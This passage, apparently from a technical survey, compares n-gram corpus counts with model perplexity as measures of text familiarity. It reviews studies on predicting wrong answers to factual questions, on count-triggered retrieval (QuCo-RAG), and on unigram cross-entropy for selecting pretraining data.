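A more radical version of the objection is that probability can't define what is unusual even if a model is perfect. For continuous data, such as measurements or pixel values, this has a mathematical basis. If the side of a square is equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1, no length is more unusual than another. But the density of the square's area $A$ is $1/(2\sqrt{A})$, which is higher for small squares than for large ones. Whether large squares seem more unusual than small ones therefore depends on whether we measure length or area. Text largely avoids this problem because it consists of discrete tokens,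 and the probability of a particular sentence doesn't change with the units. Its perplexity still depends on how many tokens the vocabulary divides it into.

The objection is serious for a researcher who uses perplexity to decide whether a text came from a given source, but less so for one who uses it only as a substitute for n-gram counts, because counts have the same weakness. A text made up entirely of the most common 6-grams in the corpus would have the highest possible log-average count but would not resemble any real document.

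## Wrong answers and benchmark scores: what each measure predicts

Researchers usually measure unfamiliarity because they expect models to make more mistakes on unfamiliar text. If n-gram frequency and perplexity were interchangeable, using both would predict mistakes little better than using either alone. Only a few studies have combined both kinds of information to predict mistakes, and they mostly used the model's confidence in its answer, which isn't the same as the perplexity of a statement.

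### Four scores for a question and its answer

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a model's answer to a factual question is wrong. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models and indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training corpus with a suffix array. They split the corpus with the models' tokenizer, so the n-gram counts and the models' probabilities refer to the same tokens.

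The questions came from three datasets. The model must answer TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions from memory. CoQA provides a passage, and most answers are short extracts from it. The stricter of two criteria counts an answer as a hallucination if it doesn't exactly match a reference answer.

The models provide two scores. Prompt log-probability is the negative logarithm of the question's perplexity, leaving out the first token, so it is the counterpart of a statement's perplexity. The other score depends on both the question $x$ and the answer $y$, which has $n$ tokens:

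$$\text{answer log-probability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Answer log-probability measures the model's confidence in its answer, given the question. A question about a minor treaty may have low perplexity even when the model spreads its probability across several possible dates for the answer.

The corpus provides two more scores. The raw-count score is the average count of a text's n-grams. The log-average count is the logarithm of this score, so both rank texts in the same order. Zhang and colleagues calculated the raw-count score for n-grams of one to five tokens in the questions and one or two tokens in the answers. They also counted occurrences of whole answers and of key phrases that GPT-4o picked out of the questions, such as "Communist Manifesto".

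The other score averages the logarithm of the n-gram probability, with a tiny constant, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, to avoid dividing by zero:

$$S_{ng} = \frac{1}{T-n+1}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\text{cnt}(g_t^{\,n})+\epsilon}{\text{cnt}(g_t^{\,n-1})+\epsilon}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, $g_t^{\,n}$ is the n-gram that starts at token $t$, and $g_t^{\,n-1}$ is the same n-gram without its last token.

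This constant can give long n-grams the best possible score when they are missing from the corpus. If a 5-gram never occurs but its first four tokens occur in sequence 1,000 times, it contributes about −25 to the sum. If that sequence never occurs either, the ratio is $\epsilon/\epsilon = 1$ and the contribution is 0, the same as for a perfectly predictable token. About 21% of the 4-grams in NQ-Open questions are missing from the corpus, so roughly a fifth of the 5-grams would get this score. The back-off method that Michaelov and colleagues used avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that 5-grams worked worse than 3-grams or 4-grams and attributed this to missing data, but the formula may have made the effect of missing data worse.

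### What counts add to the model's confidence

Answer log-probability predicted correctness better than any other single measure, including prompt log-probability, on all three datasets. Prompt counts reached an AUC of about 0.6 on the two open datasets but showed no measurable relationship with correctness on CoQA, where the model can copy the answer from the passage.

Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The simplest classifier used a single cut-off on answer log-probability. They also trained decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores. These are the test accuracies for the 7B model and trees with at most three questions in a row, with the standard deviation over five runs:

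| Dataset | Single cut-off | Tree, answer log-probability only | Tree with raw counts added | Tree with n-gram scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.772 ± 0.025 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.552 ± 0.141 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

On TriviaQA, raw counts add less than one percentage point, well within the spread. On NQ-Open, they add 13.9 points, partly because the tree without counts did worse than the single cut-off. The gain over the cut-off is 8.5 points.

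The NQ-Open figures are also very noisy. They are all close to multiples of 1/165, which suggests five test sets of 33 questions each. If so, the tree classified 97 of 165 answers correctly without counts and 120 with them, while the cut-off classified 106 correctly. When answers were graded more leniently, raw counts raised the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.501 to 0.610, with a smaller spread, so the improvement probably isn't just luck.

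Both trees with added scores also used prompt log-probability, which could have produced the gains instead of the counts. This seems unlikely on NQ-Open, since the tree with n-gram scores did no better than the tree with answer log-probability alone, even with prompt log-probability added. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether counts improve a prediction based only on prompt log-probability, which would be the most direct test of whether one measure can replace the other.

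A small gain wouldn't settle the question anyway, because two noisy measurements of the same thing usually predict better together than separately. Suppose each has a correlation $r$ with correctness and they have a correlation $\rho$ with each other. The best weighted sum of the two then has a correlation with correctness of

$$R = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If $r$ is 0.3 and $\rho$ is 0.69, $R$ is 0.33. An improvement as small as the one on TriviaQA could therefore occur even if both scores were imperfect measures of the same familiarity.

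### Why very common answers are often wrong

Zhang and colleagues found an S-shaped relationship between how common an answer is and how often it is correct. Among less common answers, often the names of real things, those with higher counts were more likely to be correct. The most common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or formulaic text.

Some of these formulaic answers don't answer the question. When asked how many episodes season 6 of *Nashville* has, the model wrote only "Q:". Each question in the prompt's solved examples began with "Q:", so the model apparently started a new question instead of answering. It gave these two characters an average log-probability of −0.38, or about 68% per token. An answer can therefore be very common in the corpus and highly probable in context without addressing the question.

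All such answers have the same n-gram score, −1.42, so a decision tree can isolate them with one cut-off above that score and one below. The raw count of "Q:" is also the same each time. Some of the benefit of counts may therefore come from detecting a formatting error, which a programmer could do without searching a corpus.

On CoQA, the frequency of the whole answer was strongly related to correctness under exact matching, but less strongly under the lenient criterion. Answer length may explain this difference, because short extracts are likely to be more frequent than long ones and less likely to include an extra word that prevents an exact match.

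### Using counts in place of confidence

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts to decide when to search Wikipedia and add the results to a model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It uses infini-gram to count how often names appear in OLMo-2's training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. Earlier systems triggered a search when the model's output showed signs of uncertainty, such as a token with a low probability.

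Before the model answers, the system averages the frequencies of the names in the question and searches if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence, if any pair of names that the sentence connects never occurs within the same 1,000 tokens of the corpus, the system searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence. These pairs resemble those that Wang and colleagues used to link questions with answers. In one example, the model confidently named the wrong director for a film, and that director and the film never appeared together in the corpus.

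Min and colleagues compared the methods on questions that require combining several facts. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Method | OLMo-2 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | OLMo-2 7B, HotpotQA | OLMo-2 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | OLMo-2 32B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.1 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 22.0 |
| One search for every question | 23.7 | 29.7 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| Best method based on the model's uncertainty | 25.3 | 25.1 | 36.0 | 30.8 |
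| QuCo-RAG | 32.7 | 35.3 | 46.8 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG does much better than the methods based on uncertainty, but the systems also differ in what they search for, so the counts may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison is between a version of QuCo-RAG with only the initial check and the system that always searches once, because both use the original question as the search query. On 2WikiMultihopQA with OLMo-2 7B, the first got 27.6% right with an average of 0.76 searches per question, and the second got 23.7% right. Name frequency therefore seems to help identify which questions benefit from a search. Min and colleagues didn't test the question's perplexity for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that counts work better than perplexity.

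The difference was largest for rare names. QuCo-RAG scored 10 to 17 points higher than the model without searches when names occurred at most 10 times in the corpus. FLARE and DRAGIN, two methods based on the model's uncertainty, scored almost the same as the model without searches on these names. They became competitive for names that occurred between 11 and 1,000 times but declined again for more common names, which Min and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

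Low probability can also trigger unnecessary searches. FLARE searches after low-probability tokens. On biomedical questions, it was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 66.4% for QuCo-RAG, and used nine times as many tokens. Min and colleagues think technical terms triggered its searches too easily. A drug's name may be hard to predict even when the model knows what the drug does.

The same counts helped models with closed training data. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50.0% with QuCo-RAG and 35.9% with the next best method, while GPT-5-chat scored 59.7% and 51.0%. This suggests that name frequencies in an open corpus are useful for other models, although the gains also reflect the system's better searches and don't measure how closely the corpora match.

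Exact matching still causes errors. A sentence that mentions "NYC" may trigger a needless search if the relevant documents all use "New York City". And two names can occur together in text that doesn't support the claim connecting them.

### A count that is also a perplexity

Counts can also describe how well an entire corpus matches a test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in several training corpora with those in standard benchmarks. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of a benchmark's words that are the word $w$, and $P(w)$ the share of the corpus's words. The unigram cross-entropy (UCE) is

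$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

A lower value means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. Kim and colleagues give a count of one to any benchmark word that never occurs in the corpus.

UCE is exactly the log-perplexity of the benchmark under a model that predicts each word from its corpus frequency alone. If the benchmark has $N$ words, the word $w$ occurs $N \times Q(w)$ times in it, so

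$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_w N\,Q(w)\log_2 P(w) = \text{UCE}(Q,P)$$

The perplexity is therefore $2^{\text{UCE}}$. Suppose half the words in a benchmark are "the", a quarter are "cell" and a quarter are "wall", and their shares of the corpus are 1/16, 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. The surprisals are 4, 10 and 12 bits, which gives a UCE of 7.5 bits and a perplexity of about 181. If "cell" and "wall" were four times as common in the corpus, the UCE would be 6.5 bits and the perplexity would be half as high.

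The perplexity here is calculated directly from the counts, so it can't conflict with frequency. UCE also avoids the log-average count's problem with very common phrases, because it averages logarithms. But unlike a neural model's perplexity, UCE doesn't use any context.

UCE also has a minimum for each benchmark. It equals the entropy of the benchmark's own words, $H(Q)$, plus a term that measures how far the corpus's word frequencies differ from them:

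$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

$H(Q)$ varies by up to 1.86 bits between benchmarks, so UCE can compare corpora on one benchmark but can't show which of two benchmarks is less familiar.

### Ranking training corpora

Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on different corpora, using the same training method at each model size. Three of the corpora were the large web collections C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the last of which favours educational text. Among models with 3.36 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens, the corpus with the lowest UCE produced the best score on all ten benchmarks, and the one with the highest UCE produced the worst.

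The best corpus depended on the test. FineWeb-Edu had the lowest UCE and the highest accuracy on school science questions, while C4 came first on practical reasoning about everyday objects and DCLM on questions about social situations. General quality alone therefore can't explain the results. But only three different rankings occurred across the ten benchmarks, so these amount to far fewer than ten independent successes. MMLU scores ranged from 23.8% to 25.2%, and guessing gives 25%, so the ranking there means little.

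There is one exception among the smallest models. On SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next, OpenWebText had a slightly lower UCE than C4 (11.23 bits against 11.24), but the model trained on it also had a lower score (40.4% against 41.5%).

One benchmark allows a comparison with the perplexity of trained neural models. LAMBADA asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, and Kim and colleagues report the models' perplexity on it. These results are for models with about 400 million parameters, trained on 8.5 billion tokens:

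| Training corpus | UCE (bits) | Perplexity from word counts | Trained model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 10.91 | 1,920 | 25.3 |
| C4 | 11.06 | 2,140 | 43.9 |
| OpenWebText | 11.18 | 2,320 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.51 | 2,930 | 77.8 |

The trained models' perplexity and the count-based perplexity rank the four corpora in the same order. The order of DCLM, C4 and FineWeb-Edu was also the same in all five random samples of each. This supports using perplexity as a sign of frequency when the text stays fixed and the training corpus changes. It doesn't show that one model's perplexity ranks different statements by frequency, and four corpora are too few to measure the strength of the relationship precisely. From DCLM to FineWeb-Edu, the trained models' perplexity rises about threefold while the count-based perplexity rises by only half, so word frequency probably doesn't explain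 the whole increase in the trained models' perplexity.

Using longer sequences didn't improve the rankings. On the nine benchmarks other than LAMBADA, UCE reproduced every accuracy order for the three large corpora, while the equivalent score for word pairs reproduced seven. One of the two it missed was MMLU, where all the models scored close to chance. Kim and colleagues argue that longer sequences are harder to use because reliable counts are scarce.

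### Choosing documents by their words

Corpora differ in many ways besides their vocabulary, so the rankings alone can't show that better-matching words improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore also changed the match within a single corpus. For each document $d$, they calculated how much its removal would change the UCE:

$$\Delta H_d = \text{UCE}(Q, P \text{ without } d) - \text{UCE}(Q,P)$$

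Removing a page of car part numbers, for example, makes every benchmark word a slightly larger share of the remaining text and so lowers the UCE. The researchers discarded documents in order, starting with those whose removal lowered the UCE most, and kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the corpus. For each selection and for the full corpus, they trained three models with 1.34 billion parameters, each on 70 billion tokens.

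On DCLM, average accuracy on the seven target benchmarks rose at every step as UCE fell, from 58.9% at 11.17 bits to 62.5% at 10.92 bits. The correlation was −0.997, and accuracy rose at a rate of about 14 percentage points per bit. UCE fell by only a quarter of a bit in total, so nobody knows whether the same rate would hold over a whole bit.

A correlation that strong is also less remarkable than it seems, because it comes from five selections in which both quantities changed steadily. The numbers from 1 to 5, for example, have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. A more informative result is that accuracy and UCE both changed most when the worst 20% of documents were removed. On FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit, mostly in the first step, so the rate depends on the corpus.

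Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend. On DCLM, it was 46.6% for the full corpus and 46.2% for the best 20%. The benchmarks' UCE also hardly changed, rising from 11.39 to 11.41 bits, so we would expect no consistent trend in accuracy if it depends on how well the corpus matches each benchmark.

The gains were only partly specific to the target benchmarks, though. When Kim and colleagues selected documents for larger models to match three of those four benchmarks, accuracy on the three rose by 1.2 points with DCLM and 1.9 with FineWeb-Edu. Selecting for the original seven benchmarks raised it by similar amounts.

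The filter uses the benchmarks' own words, so it might favour documents that contain the test questions. To check this, Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, repeated the selection on DCLM and trained a new model. The new model kept 3.4 points of the original 4.1-point gain over a random selection, so leaked questions can explain only a small part of the improvement.

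### When the same count gives different scores

UCE doesn't determine accuracy, even within one corpus. Kim and colleagues also tried BETR, which selects documents whose embeddings resemble those of benchmark questions, and DSIR, which uses counts of single words and word pairs. For the 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM, both selections had a UCE of 11.08 bits on the target benchmarks, but the model scored 63.0% with BETR's selection and 59.9% with DSIR's. BETR also slightly beat the UCE filter's 62.5%, although that filter reached a much lower UCE.

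On the same samples, the filter based on single words lowered UCE by 0.27 bits, while a filter based on three-word sequences lowered it by only 0.18. But models trained on the two selections had the same target accuracy, 62.39%, in the single run that Kim and colleagues compared. Selecting documents by their words can raise accuracy, but a lower UCE doesn't always mean a better model.

Word counts fail most clearly at predicting scores on grammar tests. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The model trained on DCLM, which had the lowest UCE (12.42 bits), was right only 61.0% of the time, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which had the highest (12.87 bits), was right 80.9% of the time. Like the sentence score of Lu and colleagues, UCE ignores word order, which a trained model's perplexity takes into account.
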